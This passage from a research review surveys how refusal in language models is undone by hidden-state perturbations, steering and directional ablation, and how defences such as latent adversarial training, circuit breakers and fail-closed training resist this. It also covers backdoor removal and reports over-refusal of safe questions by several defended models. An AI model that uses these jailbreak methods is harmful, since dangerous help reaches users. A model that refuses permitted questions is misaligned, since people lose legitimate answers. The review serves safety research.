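where η is the learning rate. After training, the developers delete the removable weights and, ideally, the hazardous knowledge with them. Compared with data filtering, the method removed more of the targeted knowledge for the same general ability, especially when some labels were wrong. One plausible reason is that the removable weights already help to predict a mislabelled document on the same subject, so it leaves less for the general weights to learn. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as much retraining as it did after conventional unlearning.

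*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a separate module to the network for each category of dangerous knowledge and trains the modules selectively. A developer can then switch each module on or off, so one round of pretraining with three modules yields 2³ = 8 versions of the model, from one with all the dangerous knowledge to one with none.

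Roland and colleagues want to limit dangerous knowledge to trusted users rather than delete it for everyone. A vaccine researcher, for example, may need virology that a developer would rather withhold from the public. They also want to avoid the expense of training a separate model for each group. A company that hosts its model can keep all the modules and decide who gets which, but one that releases the weights has to delete the dangerous modules first, since anyone who downloads a module can switch it on.

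AE Studio, where most of the researchers work, reports that one GRAM model can approximate several models, each trained with a different category of data filtered out, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. According to the company's newsletter, the knowledge stayed removed when the researchers simulated attackers trying to fine-tune it back in, while the same attack on a leading unlearning method restored knowledge almost to its original level. GRAM's advantage grew with model size. The developers ran these tests themselves, and independent attackers may find approaches they didn't try.

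Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, says that nobody has tested GRAM at the scale of the most capable models and that none of its Claude models use it. The tests measured how well a model predicts text on a subject, which only indirectly shows whether it could help someone with a real task.

Some dangerous knowledge may also be impossible to separate from the rest. Much of what a person would need to make a pathogen more dangerous is ordinary biology, and a model that knows the field well could work out part of what its developers withheld. Anthropic calls this a deeper open problem for both filtering and modules. A user can also paste a document containing the missing facts into the prompt, and a model that never learned them may still be able to reason about them. Developers who keep knowledge out of the weights therefore still need the model to refuse dangerous requests.

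## How small an internal change undoes refusal, and what does that prove?

Most safety-trained models still contain dangerous information, so their safety depends heavily on whether they keep refusing to share it. Several research groups have made refusals fail with internal changes that they call small or minor. Calling a change small means little unless it is compared with the hidden state it alters. A change of length 5 is 1% of the length of a hidden state of length 500, but as long as a hidden state of length 5. Even a change that is small by this measure may undo refusal without revealing how the model produces refusals.

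### The likelihood of the original reply

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how easily an internal change makes a model stop giving a safe answer. They published a revised version in 2026 as *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*.

They first record the model's ordinary reply y to a request x. Then they change the hidden states and calculate how likely the model still is to give exactly that reply:

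NLL = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

A higher negative log-likelihood (NLL) means a less likely reply. Suppose a three-token refusal has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Its NLL is 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.69 = 1.02. If an internal change lowers the first probability to 0.3, the NLL rises to 2.12. A steep rise after a given change means the model is sensitive to changes in that direction.

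The measure needs no harmful reference text or human labels, so researchers can apply it to any open-weight model. But the NLL goes up with any departure from the original reply, whether the model complies, refuses in other words, or writes nonsense. Gu and colleagues therefore used another model, QwQ-32B, to judge whether the new reply was harmful.

### Results by model and layer

Gu and colleagues took 100 requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful instructions, and ran them on 12 open-weight models. They added a random vector to the hidden states at one layer, then repeated the test at every other layer, which came to 43,200 runs. The table gives the share of requests that produced a reply judged harmful in the eight models that are not specialised for reasoning:

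| Model | No change | Change at the most vulnerable layer | Change at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 46% | 59% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety-trained | 12% | 47% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26% | 63% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, safety-trained | 11% | 43% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 49% | 66% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety-trained | 18% | 42% | 92% |
| Llama 2 13B, safety-trained | 6% | 23% | 52% |
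| Llama 3.3 70B, safety-trained | 11% | 33% | 77% |

The last column counts a request as a success if the change worked at one layer or more, which gives each request between 28 and 80 chances. This makes the column very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly called 5% of safe replies harmful, and its mistakes were independent, 32 layers would produce at least one false success for 81% of requests. Real mistakes would tend to fall on the same requests, so the true inflation is probably smaller. Still, the judge, QwQ, agreed with human labels on only 79 of 100 replies, and Gu and colleagues do not report how many of its errors were false alarms.

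The middle column is more reliable, though choosing the worst layer after seeing the results inflates it too. For Llama 3.1 8B, it shows 42% after safety training and 66% without it, a larger gap than the average over three random draws. The safety-trained model's draws gave 42%, 56% and 65%, averaging 54%, and the base model's gave 66%, 60% and 55%, averaging 60%. Most of the protection visible in the unaltered models had gone.

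Vulnerability also varied by layer, tending to peak in the middle of the safety-trained models and nearer the output in the base models. Many models had several peaks. In 2025 Gu and colleagues stressed that successes concentrate around "fragile layers". In the 2026 version they conclude nearly the opposite, that the most vulnerable layer is unstable and researchers should not look for a single weak point. Differences between requests were more consistent. A request that failed at a given layer usually failed at most later layers too.

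### How big was the change?

The 2025 abstract refers to "minor latent shifts", but the shifts were large. Gu and colleagues rescaled each random vector so that its entries had the same average and the same spread as the entries of the hidden state. For a vector with d entries, those two quantities fix the length:

length² = d × (average² + spread²)

The added vector was therefore exactly as long as the hidden state. Two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the sum is about 1.41 times as long as the original hidden state and points roughly 45° away from it.

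Other interventions are smaller. *From Stories to Features* (2026), which steers models with vectors for more than a thousand pairs of opposing concepts, uses 10%, 25% and 50% of the typical length of a hidden state at the same layer. Directional ablation moves a hidden state by its cosine similarity with the refusal direction times its length. Epifantsev and colleagues measured that similarity in Llama 3.1 8B at layer 11, and their figures imply a move of about 34% of the length for clearly harmful prompts. For the hazardous questions that the model mostly refused, the move would be only 11–12%. (Ablation acts at every layer, so these figures understate the total intervention.)

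So a well-chosen change can be several times smaller than a random one and still undo refusal. The two also seem to work differently. In a model with 4,096 entries per hidden state, a random vector as long as the hidden state typically moves it along the refusal direction by only 1/64 of its length, or 1.6%, which is far too little to cancel the refusal signal. Random noise more plausibly works by diluting that signal, though Gu and colleagues did not test this. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size, so when noise makes the hidden state 1.41 times as long, its original contents shrink to 71% of their former strength.

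Gu and colleagues also tried a vector calculated from a gradient, scaled the same way. At the most vulnerable layer, it raised the success rate from 41% to 82% in the safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B and from 45% to 74% in the safety-trained Qwen2.5 7B. The rate changed less in the base models, rising 18 points for Qwen and falling 5 for Llama. These results fit their conclusion that safety training leaves particularly steep directions around a refusal. Their other evidence is weaker. The NLL rose about 2.4 times as steeply in the gradient-based direction as in a random one, but according to the 2025 version, that test used 20 samples and a base model, which had no safety training to create the effect.

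### What random directions are for

Researchers usually include random directions as a control. If a direction represents refusal, changing it should have a much larger effect than changing an arbitrary direction by the same amount. Several of Wollschläger and colleagues' independent directions passed this test, as did Joad and colleagues' refusal features.

Researchers can judge the effect of a meaningful vector only by comparing it with random vectors of the same length. When random vectors as long as the hidden state were added, the safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to between 42% and 65% of all requests at the worst layer, compared with 18% when nothing was changed. A researcher who added a meaningful vector of that length and got 50% would have learned nothing about the effect of its meaning. Gu and colleagues report success rates for only one size of random change, so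 their experiment does not show the smallest size that works.

### The 4,862 cases and the training remedy

Gu and colleagues collected their successes into a benchmark, ASABench, with 4,862 cases from the eight models in the table. Each case records the request, the layer, the original reply and the altered reply. The benchmark includes only cases where QwQ classified the original reply as safe and the altered one as unsafe. The eight models have 296 layers in total, so testing 100 requests at each layer gave 29,600 combinations, of which about one in six qualified.

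They used 60% of the cases for a training method called layer-wise adversarial patch training (LAPT). It adds a random vector at the layer where the model failed and adjusts the weights to make the original safe reply likely again. After only 20 updates, they blended the new weights with the old:

W = λ W_trained + (1 − λ) W_original

They chose the largest λ, up to 0.5, that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, within five percentage points. The table shows the success rate of random changes at the most vulnerable layer on the remaining cases, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

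| Model | λ | Success before | Success after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 0.2 | 33% | 20% | 39% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety-trained | 0.5 | 60% | 28% | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.3 | 44% | 25% | 65% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, safety-trained | 0.5 | 36% | 13% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.2 | 40% | 20% | 41% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety-trained | 0.1 | 35% | 30% | 82% | 79% |

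LAPT helped every model, but the safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B improved by only five points. It could take only a tenth of the new weights before it lost too much general ability. On HEx-PHI, a separate set of harmful requests tested with no internal change applied, LAPT cut the success rate from 62.8% to 15.7% in the safety-trained Qwen and from 37.1% to 33.4% in the safety-trained Llama.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from the perturbations. LAPT also gives the model extra practice at producing safe replies, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same replies might have helped too. Gu and colleagues ran that comparison but reported only training time and memory use. They did not measure over-refusal. They also drew all the cases from the same 100 requests and don't say whether they kept the training and test requests separate.

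They warn that LAPT may lead to "whack-a-mole" because the most vulnerable layer moved after training, for example from layer 14 to layer 19 in the safety-trained Qwen. But their separate layer-by-layer analysis had already put that model's peak at layer 19 before any LAPT, so two measurements of the unchanged model differed by as much as the apparent move. Their other result is better supported: vulnerability fell at most layers, including ones where the training had added no perturbation.

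### Are newer and larger models easier to steer?

Unlike a random vector, a concept vector is supposed to represent something. In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025; published in *Science* in February 2026), Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues extracted vectors for 512 concepts, including fears, moods and places. They found that newer and larger models were more steerable and that the vectors worked across languages.

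Their method, the recursive feature machine, trains a predictor f to recognise a concept from hidden states and finds the direction to which f is most sensitive. It does this by taking the gradient g of f at each hidden state and averaging the products of its entries:

M = average of g gᵀ

The concept vector is the direction in which M is largest. If two hidden states give the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1), M has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, and its other entries cancel to zero. The concept vector is then the first axis, because the predictor's output changes sharply along it at both points. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on one graphics processor were enough to find and steer a concept.

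The claim about size and age rests on a comparison of steerability in three Llama models, which differ in more than size and date. The result also depends on how researchers extract the vectors, since *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) steered about 95% of the same 512 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B with a different method. A larger model may simply write more recognisable text about a concept, which would raise its score with a judge. UC San Diego says the researchers could not test closed models such as Claude.

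Easier steering does not mean weaker refusals either. Of the safety-trained models that Gu and colleagues tested without specialised reasoning training, the two largest held up best against random changes, and one of them, Llama 2 13B, was also the oldest. Large models may also resist some steering. McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama 3.3 70B towards the subject of body positions while it answered a mathematics question, and found evidence that the model could detect the digression and correct itself. They did not try steering it towards harmful content, so we don't know whether the same mechanism would protect a refusal.

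### From breaking refusal to explaining it

Radhakrishnan told MIT News that language models "have these concepts in them, but they're not all actively exposed". Steering is evidence that a model can express a concept when its hidden states are pushed in a certain direction, but it is weaker evidence about what the model does without steering. Taking the battery out of a smoke alarm silences it, but the battery isn't the part that detects smoke. Five problems make it hard to infer how refusal works from an intervention that undoes it.

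**Unnatural hidden states.** The altered state may be unlike anything a prompt could produce. To reduce this risk, Gu and colleagues matched the average and spread of their random vectors to those of real hidden states. That match doesn't make the vectors natural, since shuffling a hidden state's entries would preserve both statistics and destroy everything it represented. A more informative check compares the altered quantity with its values on ordinary prompts. Epifantsev and colleagues found that harmless prompts in Llama 3.1 had a cosine similarity of about 0.03 with the refusal direction. Ablation sets this similarity to zero, so it leaves the hidden state close to where harmless prompts already are along that direction. A harmful request combined with a weak refusal signal could still be unnatural, but Arditi and colleagues showed that real text can produce this combination. In Qwen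 1.8B, an adversarial suffix lowered the similarity to about the level of harmless requests.

A probe may find a property in hidden states that has no effect on the reply. To check, researchers change the part of the model that the probe reads and see whether behaviour changes. Wei and colleagues did this with attention heads in Llama 2. Removing the heads whose outputs best predicted harmfulness weakened refusal less than removing weights chosen for their effect on refusals, so the most accurate probes did not identify the parts that mattered most for refusal.

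An intervention that changes a model's reply can still mislead researchers about what normally causes that reply. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described how this can happen, in work on patching that replaces only part of a hidden state. Suppose x is 2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, but no later layer reads it, while y would affect refusal but is 0 for every ordinary prompt. Neither number explains why the model refuses. If a researcher removes the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 from the harmful state (2, 0), whose overlap with that direction is 1.41, the result is (1, −1). The intervention has pushed y below zero and suppressed refusal through a dormant pathway, which the model never uses by itself.

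Makelov and colleagues check for this error by splitting the direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, then repeating the patch with only the first part. In the example, that part is y. Both kinds of request have y = 0, so patching y alone has no effect. A difference in means is less prone to this error than a direction found by an optimiser. In the example, the difference in means would lie along x and have no effect, whereas an optimiser looking for any direction that works could find the diagonal. Wollschläger and colleagues did use an optimiser, but they also found that changing a prompt's text could weaken one of their independent directions, so at least that one is not dormant.

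An average effect can hide prompts on which steering fails or backfires. If a vector changes the refusal score by −6 on two prompts and +3 on a third, the average is −3, even though the vector increased refusal on the third prompt. Steering tends to be more reliable when the individual differences used to compute the vector point in similar directions, and when the two groups of training examples are well separated along it. Reporting results for each prompt, using prompts that played no part in finding the vector, can reveal these failures. Gu and colleagues measured success for every request at every layer and found that some requests are vulnerable at almost every layer. Kumar and Ahuja looked for a separate explanation of each jailbreak.

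A damaged model may stop refusing because it can no longer write a refusal. To guard against this, *From Stories to Features* rates each reply from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the prompt and fluency, then takes the harmonic mean. A reply that scores 2, 2 and 0 gets zero, where an ordinary average would give it 1.33. In *Same recipe, different curves*, a post in a personal newsletter, bamdad reports that without such a check, the largest apparent effect of a vector for formal language in Mistral, far above any other, came from repetitive, degenerate text.

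Gu and colleagues told their judge to count nonsense as safe. They also found that without rescaling, the random vectors made Llama models repeat fragments of words. But even a coherent reply can fail to provide harmful help. Their printed example of a coherent altered reply is a single sentence that announces a guide to making a bomb but gives no instructions. They limited the replies in their benchmark to 50 tokens, so many of the recorded failures may show the start of compliance rather than a usable answer.

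### What counts as good evidence

An explanation of refusal in terms of some internal variable is convincing when four things hold. Removing the variable suppresses refusal and adding it induces refusal. Random changes of the same size do much less. The model keeps its other abilities. And ordinary inputs move the same variable, so that the researcher has found something the model uses and not merely a way to interfere with it. The refusal direction and Gu and colleagues' random changes compare as follows:

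| Evidence | Refusal direction | Random change as long as the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and addition both work | Yes, in 13 open chat models | There is no specific variable to remove or add |
| Random controls fail | Yes, for related directions and features | The change is itself random |
| Other abilities survive | Mostly, with some loss on TruthfulQA | Not measured while the change is in place |
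| Real prompts move the same variable | Yes, with a suffix in Qwen 1.8B and a change of answer format in Llama 3.1 | Not tested |

Many refusals fail when random changes heavily disturb a model's hidden states. This is evidence that refusal is fragile, but it reveals little about the mechanism. The evidence for the refusal direction is much better, although it comes from several models and no single study has met all four conditions in one model.

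Even then, the lasting effects of training would be in the model's weights, not in the direction, because a hidden state exists only while the model runs. When Wei and colleagues froze the weights that mattered most for refusal in Llama 2, fine-tuning the other weights still removed refusal. Researchers can therefore identify the variable that controls refusal on today's prompts without knowing which weights a developer would have to protect.

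## Can safety training be made to withstand internal changes?

If developers can train a model to refuse even while its hidden states are being altered, they may not need to know which weights produce the refusal. Since 2024, researchers have tried perturbing the hidden states or removing the refusal direction during training, and making the states that produce harmful text unusable. Others leave the weights unchanged and monitor or correct the hidden states while the model runs.

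### Training against the worst perturbation

Latent adversarial training sets two optimisers against each other. In simplified notation, Casper and colleagues write the problem as

min over weights W of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(h(x) + δ, y) ]

L is the loss, which is high when the model is unlikely to give the desired reply y to the prompt x. The inner optimiser keeps the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation δ, no longer than ε, that raises the loss most when added to the hidden state h(x). The outer optimiser keeps that perturbation in place and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. LAPT, the remedy that Gu and colleagues tried, has no inner search because it uses random vectors.

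The toy refusal score from earlier, 0.6x + 0.8y − 2, illustrates one round. A harmful prompt at (5, 2) scores 2.6, so the model refuses. If the limit is 3, the inner step moves the hidden state 3 units against the gradient to (3.2, −0.4), where the score is −0.4 and the model complies. The outer step then has to make the score positive despite this push.

It could do so by changing the −2 in the formula to −1, which raises the perturbed score to 0.6. But this would also raise the score of a harmless prompt at (1, 1) from −0.6 to 0.4, so the model would refuse it too. A better solution changes the earlier layers to move the harmful prompt to (5.6, 2.8), where its score is 3.6. A push of 3 then lowers the score only to 0.6, and the harmless prompt stays at −0.6. Both solutions preserve the refusal of the harmful prompt equally well, so researchers usually add harmless conversations to the training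 to penalise needless refusals. The next round searches for a new perturbation because the weights have changed.

Casper and colleagues tested the method on failures absent from the training examples. They planted hidden triggers (backdoors) in several models, then fine-tuned the models on clean data while perturbing either the input or the hidden states. For an image classifier, they plotted a curve of the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and resistance to 18 unfamiliar attacks. Perturbing hidden states improved the area under this curve by 68% more than perturbing images did. For a text classifier, the advantage was only about 1%. In some configurations, training with either kind of perturbation made a language model respond more strongly to its hidden trigger.

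### Aiming the perturbation at a harmful reply

An inner optimiser that only pushes the model away from a refusal can succeed by making it write nonsense. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a specific target instead, a harmful reply ỹ:

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(h(x) + δ, ỹ)

The outer step then trains the model to refuse under the perturbation that made this reply most likely. The perturbations apply only to the prompt tokens, at four layers spread through the network.

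In their test on the safety-trained Llama 3 8B, the researchers compared ordinary refusal training with a version that perturbed both the embeddings and the deeper hidden states. A model judge scored the attacks:

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of direct harmful requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Success of prompts rewritten by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
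| Success when the reply starts harmfully | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Success of gradient-optimised suffixes | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for much of the improvement against three of the four attacks in the table. The perturbations removed most of the remaining failures and were essential against rewritten prompts, where refusal training alone increased failures. They also lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 2.5 points. The judge may have overcounted the failures that remained, since the researchers' own reading suggested that in some cases most of the replies it counted as successful attacks were false alarms. But the researchers also found prompts by hand that still got past the training.

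Latent adversarial training took about nine times as much computation as plain refusal training. R2D2, an earlier method that searches for adversarial suffixes throughout training, took more than 6,500 times as much. In Llama 2 7B, latent adversarial training matched or outperformed R2D2 on all but one measure.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found a better way to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger. They tested five models that behaved harmfully when a prompt contained a secret phrase. Preference optimisation alone left most of this behaviour in place, but adding hidden-state perturbations as a substitute for the unknown trigger suppressed it in all five.

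### Making the search cheaper

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that an eight-step inner search takes about two-thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training. In July 2026 they proposed two ways to reduce the computation.

The first way to reduce computation is to run the search on a smaller copy of the model. For each neuron in the MLPs, the researchers multiply its activation by its gradient, add up the absolute values over a set of examples, and discard the quarter of neurons with the lowest totals. The inner optimiser finds a perturbation on this reduced copy, and the outer step applies it to the full model. In the small Pythia 1.4B, attacks on the finished model succeeded 33% of the time with this selection, but 95% of the time when the researchers discarded random neurons. When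 they used the same selection method but discarded half of the neurons, attacks succeeded 89% of the time.

The other saving is to freeze the model and train only a small correction to its hidden states:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Ah + b − Rh)

R extracts a few numbers from the hidden state, and the trained values A and b determine what those numbers should be instead. The formula replaces the old numbers with the new ones and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, the number of trained values is only 0.0066% of the number of model weights. The correction has to cover several consecutive tokens at the end of the prompt, because attention can carry an attack's effects past a single corrected token.

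Together these changes cut the computation per training step by an average of 29.6% across three models, but by only 16% in the largest, Llama 3.1 8B. With these changes, optimised suffixes succeeded against that model 15% of the time, compared with 2% after full latent adversarial training and 97% with no defence. All of these figures come from text classifiers, and the main comparison uses film reviews, where a successful attack flips the label between positive and negative. It is therefore still unknown whether training with these shortcuts would protect a refusal.

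### Circuit breakers

Latent adversarial training strengthens refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, instead try to make harmful text impossible to continue once a refusal has failed. They compare each hidden state in the model being trained with the same state in a frozen copy of the original. On harmful text, the loss is

max(0, cos(h_new, h_original))

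The loss on harmful text reaches zero when the new hidden state is at right angles to the old one. Suppose a passage of harmful instructions originally produced the state (3, 4). Training might move it to (4, −3), which has a cosine of 0 with the original. Later layers learned to continue the text from states close to (3, 4), so they can't continue it from the new state, and the model writes nonsense or stops being useful. On harmless text, a separate loss penalises any distance between the old and new states.

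The method needs examples that produce the harmful states. A model that refuses the request would never reach those states, so the researchers often removed the request and trained on the harmful answer alone. This gives the model practice at interrupting an answer that has already begun. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary safety training lacks this practice.

In Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate across nine attacks and unmodified requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. When the researchers wrote the start of a harmful reply for the model, the rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Two attacks on the model's internals also succeeded less often. The success rate fell from 80.4% to 9.6% for altering the embeddings, and from 91.2% to 8.7% for steering the hidden states away from refusal. The model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, dropped slightly from 8.05 to 8.00. Refusals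 of harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

The protection depends on which harms the training examples cover. When the researchers trained separate models on six categories of harm, each model best resisted requests in its own category, and training on cybercrime generalised less well than training on broader illegal activities. The researchers limited their claims to single-turn conversations.

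### Training with the refusal direction removed

If researchers already know which internal change the model must withstand, they can train against it without using an optimiser. Yu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, use directional ablation as the attack. They compute a refusal direction from 32 harmful and harmless instructions, remove it from the hidden states, and train the model to refuse harmful requests without it. The direction shifts as the weights change, so they recompute it every four training steps. A later method, DeepRefusal, removes the direction at random layers and tokens, and trains the model on replies that begin with harmful text.

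*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) argues that both methods still defend a single mechanism. The paper borrows its terms from engineering, where a lock is fail-open if it opens when the power fails and fail-closed if it stays shut. Ordinary chat models are fail-open because losing one refusal direction is enough to make them comply, even though they have others.

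One of Coalson and Hong's experiments supports this diagnosis. A jailbreak that succeeded 82.0% of the time against a version of Gemma 2 9B reduced the hidden states' activity along the refusal direction by 96.4%. When they restored that activity while the model wrote its reply, the success rate fell to zero. Adding a random vector of the same length instead lowered the rate only to 80.0%.

Their training, published in February 2026, runs for up to ten rounds. Each round uses the gradient-based search from Wollschläger and colleagues to find a direction that currently controls refusal. It then removes this direction and every direction from earlier rounds:

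h′ = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span all the directions found so far, so the formula applies directional ablation to all of those directions at once. With them removed, the model can lower its loss on harmful prompts only by learning to refuse without using them. A second term, computed with nothing removed, keeps the model's token probabilities on harmless prompts close to those of the original model.

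Suppose a model refuses when 0.6x + 0.8y is above 2. Removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) disables the refusal. If training then teaches the model to also refuse whenever a third number, z, is above 2, removing (0.6, 0.8) no longer disables it. The next round removes both, so the model has to learn to refuse based on something else.

### Did the backup directions work?

In the trained Llama 3 8B, removing all ten learned directions raised attack success from 0% to only 1%. Coalson and Hong compared this with a training variant that removed only the newest direction in each round. The resulting model also learned several directions that could trigger refusal, but removing them one after another raised attack success to 97%. A model can evidently have many refusal directions without any of them serving as a backup when others are removed.

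The 1% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the final training round removes the same ten directions. It shows that the training carried over to new prompts, but a better test uses directions that played no part in the training. Coalson and Hong ran such a test on four models. They computed a difference in means and ran a new gradient-based search, then removed each resulting direction separately. The results for Llama 3 8B, with several competing defences, were:

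| Training | Average success of six jailbreaks | Success with the difference in means removed | Success with a newly optimised direction removed | XSTest safe questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.9% | 92.0% | 93.0% | 98% |
| Replies that start harmfully and turn into refusals | 2.2% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 26% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 3.0% | 0.0% | 13.5% | 18% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.0% | 51.5% | 23.5% | 60% |
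| DeepRefusal | 1.8% | 16.0% | 37.5% | 70% |
| Fail-closed training | 0.5% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 92% |

Fail-closed training fully withstood the difference in means, but a single new direction found by the optimiser raised attack success to 17.0% in one model. That model therefore did not have a complete backup for every direction. Its attack success rate was still far below 93.0%, and the rate in the other three models was at most 1.5%.

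A model trained to resist one kind of internal change may not resist another. In the table, the model given latent adversarial training had learned to withstand perturbations chosen by an optimiser, but it still complied with half of the harmful requests after directional ablation removed its difference in means. The training limited the size of the perturbations and applied them at a few layers, whereas directional ablation acts at every layer and token.

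Several of the defences with low attack success also refused most of the safe questions, and a model that refuses nearly everything is easy to make robust. Models given fail-closed training refused far fewer safe questions, but they had the advantage of training on questions in the same style as the test questions. Coalson and Hong included 200 of XSTest's safe questions in the training data and used 50 others for the test.

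Different tests of over-refusal can lead to opposite conclusions about the same training method. Sheshadri and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B answered 96.2% of their harmless requests after latent adversarial training. Coalson and Hong found that a Llama 2 7B model trained with the same method answered 10% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 72% for the original model. Both sets of requests resemble harmful ones in some way, so a developer would need more than one such test.

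Across five models, jailbreaks succeeded 1.6% of the time after fail-closed training and 2.1% after latent adversarial training, a difference too small to be sure of. Fail-closed training has a clearer advantage in compute. It needs about two forward and two backward passes per weight update, compared with about eleven of each for latent adversarial training.

### Where the backup fails

In Llama 3 8B, the first five of the ten directions were more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, while the last five were close to inactive on both. Adding a direction to harmless prompts pushed compliance below 80% for five of the ten, and below 10% for three of those five. Coalson and Hong suspect that the model learned in the later rounds to refuse in ways that a single direction can't capture. If so, it has fewer backup directions than training rounds, and it has at least one form of refusal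 that nobody has located.

Jailbreaks weakened the first five directions by 10% to 58%, but no attack suppressed all five at once. The defence also held up reasonably well against repeated attempts. With 7,200 random variations of each request, at least one variation succeeded for 14% of requests in Llama 2 7B, down from 98% before the training.

Fail-closed training gave Llama 3 8B little protection when someone else wrote the start of its reply. Given the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer, the trained model continued harmfully 83.5–87.5% of the time. Circuit breakers had reduced the success rate of a similar attack on the same model to 3.3%. The difference makes sense because fail-closed training rewards a refusal from the first word, so the model gets no practice at stopping partway, while circuit breakers act on the hidden states of the harmful answer itself. In both Gemma models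 and Qwen2.5 14B, however, the rate of harmful continuations after fail-closed training was at most 5.5%.

Coalson and Hong tested no models trained to reason in writing before they answer, whose refusal directions could be different or harder to find.

### Correcting hidden states while the model runs

Steering can strengthen refusal as well as suppress it, without changing the model's weights. But it is hard to strengthen refusal of harmful requests without also affecting the model's other behavior.

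Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, look for the features that a jailbreak changes. They run a harmful request by itself and again inside a jailbreak template, then compare sparse-autoencoder features at the tokens of the request, which are identical in both. A statistical test picks out features that shift consistently. While the model runs, their method, CC-Delta, pushes those features back towards their usual values. A fixed choice of features and strength amounts to adding one vector v:

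h′ = h + v

The autoencoder helps choose the vector but doesn't have to run afterwards, so the defence adds almost no computation. Only templates with text before the request are useful for the comparison, because text after the request doesn't change the request's hidden states. Even so, vectors computed from five templates also helped against jailbreaks that rewrote the request completely.

In tests on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, CC-Delta gave better trade-offs between safety and other abilities than adding an ordinary difference in means. It matched the safety of latent adversarial training in Llama 3.1 8B with less harm to other abilities, but latent adversarial training reached higher levels of safety in the other three models. Although MMLU scores stayed almost unchanged under CC-Delta, the models became worse at following instructions, roughly in proportion to the gain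 in safety. Assogba and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks and instruction following are closely linked. Many jailbreaks are elaborate instructions, so a model may resist them because it follows instructions less faithfully.

In the same comparison, circuit breakers did poorly because three of the four models gave barely fluent replies with them. But the researchers rated fluency on replies to harmful requests, where broken text is a sign that the circuit breaker worked, so the low score is weak evidence of how fluent the models' ordinary replies are.

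### Steering towards refusal

A more direct approach amplifies whatever refusal signal is already there:

h′ = h + α(h · r̂)r̂

Steering with α = 1 raises an overlap of 2 with the refusal direction to 4. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, applied this steering to models that take images and video as well as text, using a refusal direction computed from text alone. The direction also worked on images, and at most layers the steered models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones. But steering at one layer of Gemma 3 4B made it refuse 96.4% of the safe images too.

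This happened because images generally lay along the refusal direction, whether or not they were safe. D'Incà and colleagues corrected for this by measuring the average hidden state for meaningless, randomly coloured images and subtracting it. Suppose an unsafe photograph has an overlap of 5 with the refusal direction, a safe one has 4, and the coloured images average 4.5. Without the correction, steering pushes both photographs towards refusal. With it, the overlap is 0.5 for the unsafe photograph and −0.5 for the safe one. The full method steers only when the corrected overlap is positive, so it does not steer the safe photograph. It also limits how far each hidden state can move.

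The researchers report a 59.4% gain in refusals on video jailbreaks for Qwen3-VL, with little loss of ordinary ability. They counted refusals by matching stock phrases, which does not measure how harmful the other replies were. The method can only amplify a signal that already exists, so it would not help in cases such as the persuasive prompts whose hidden states in Llama 2 fell on the harmless side.

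### Classifiers that read hidden states

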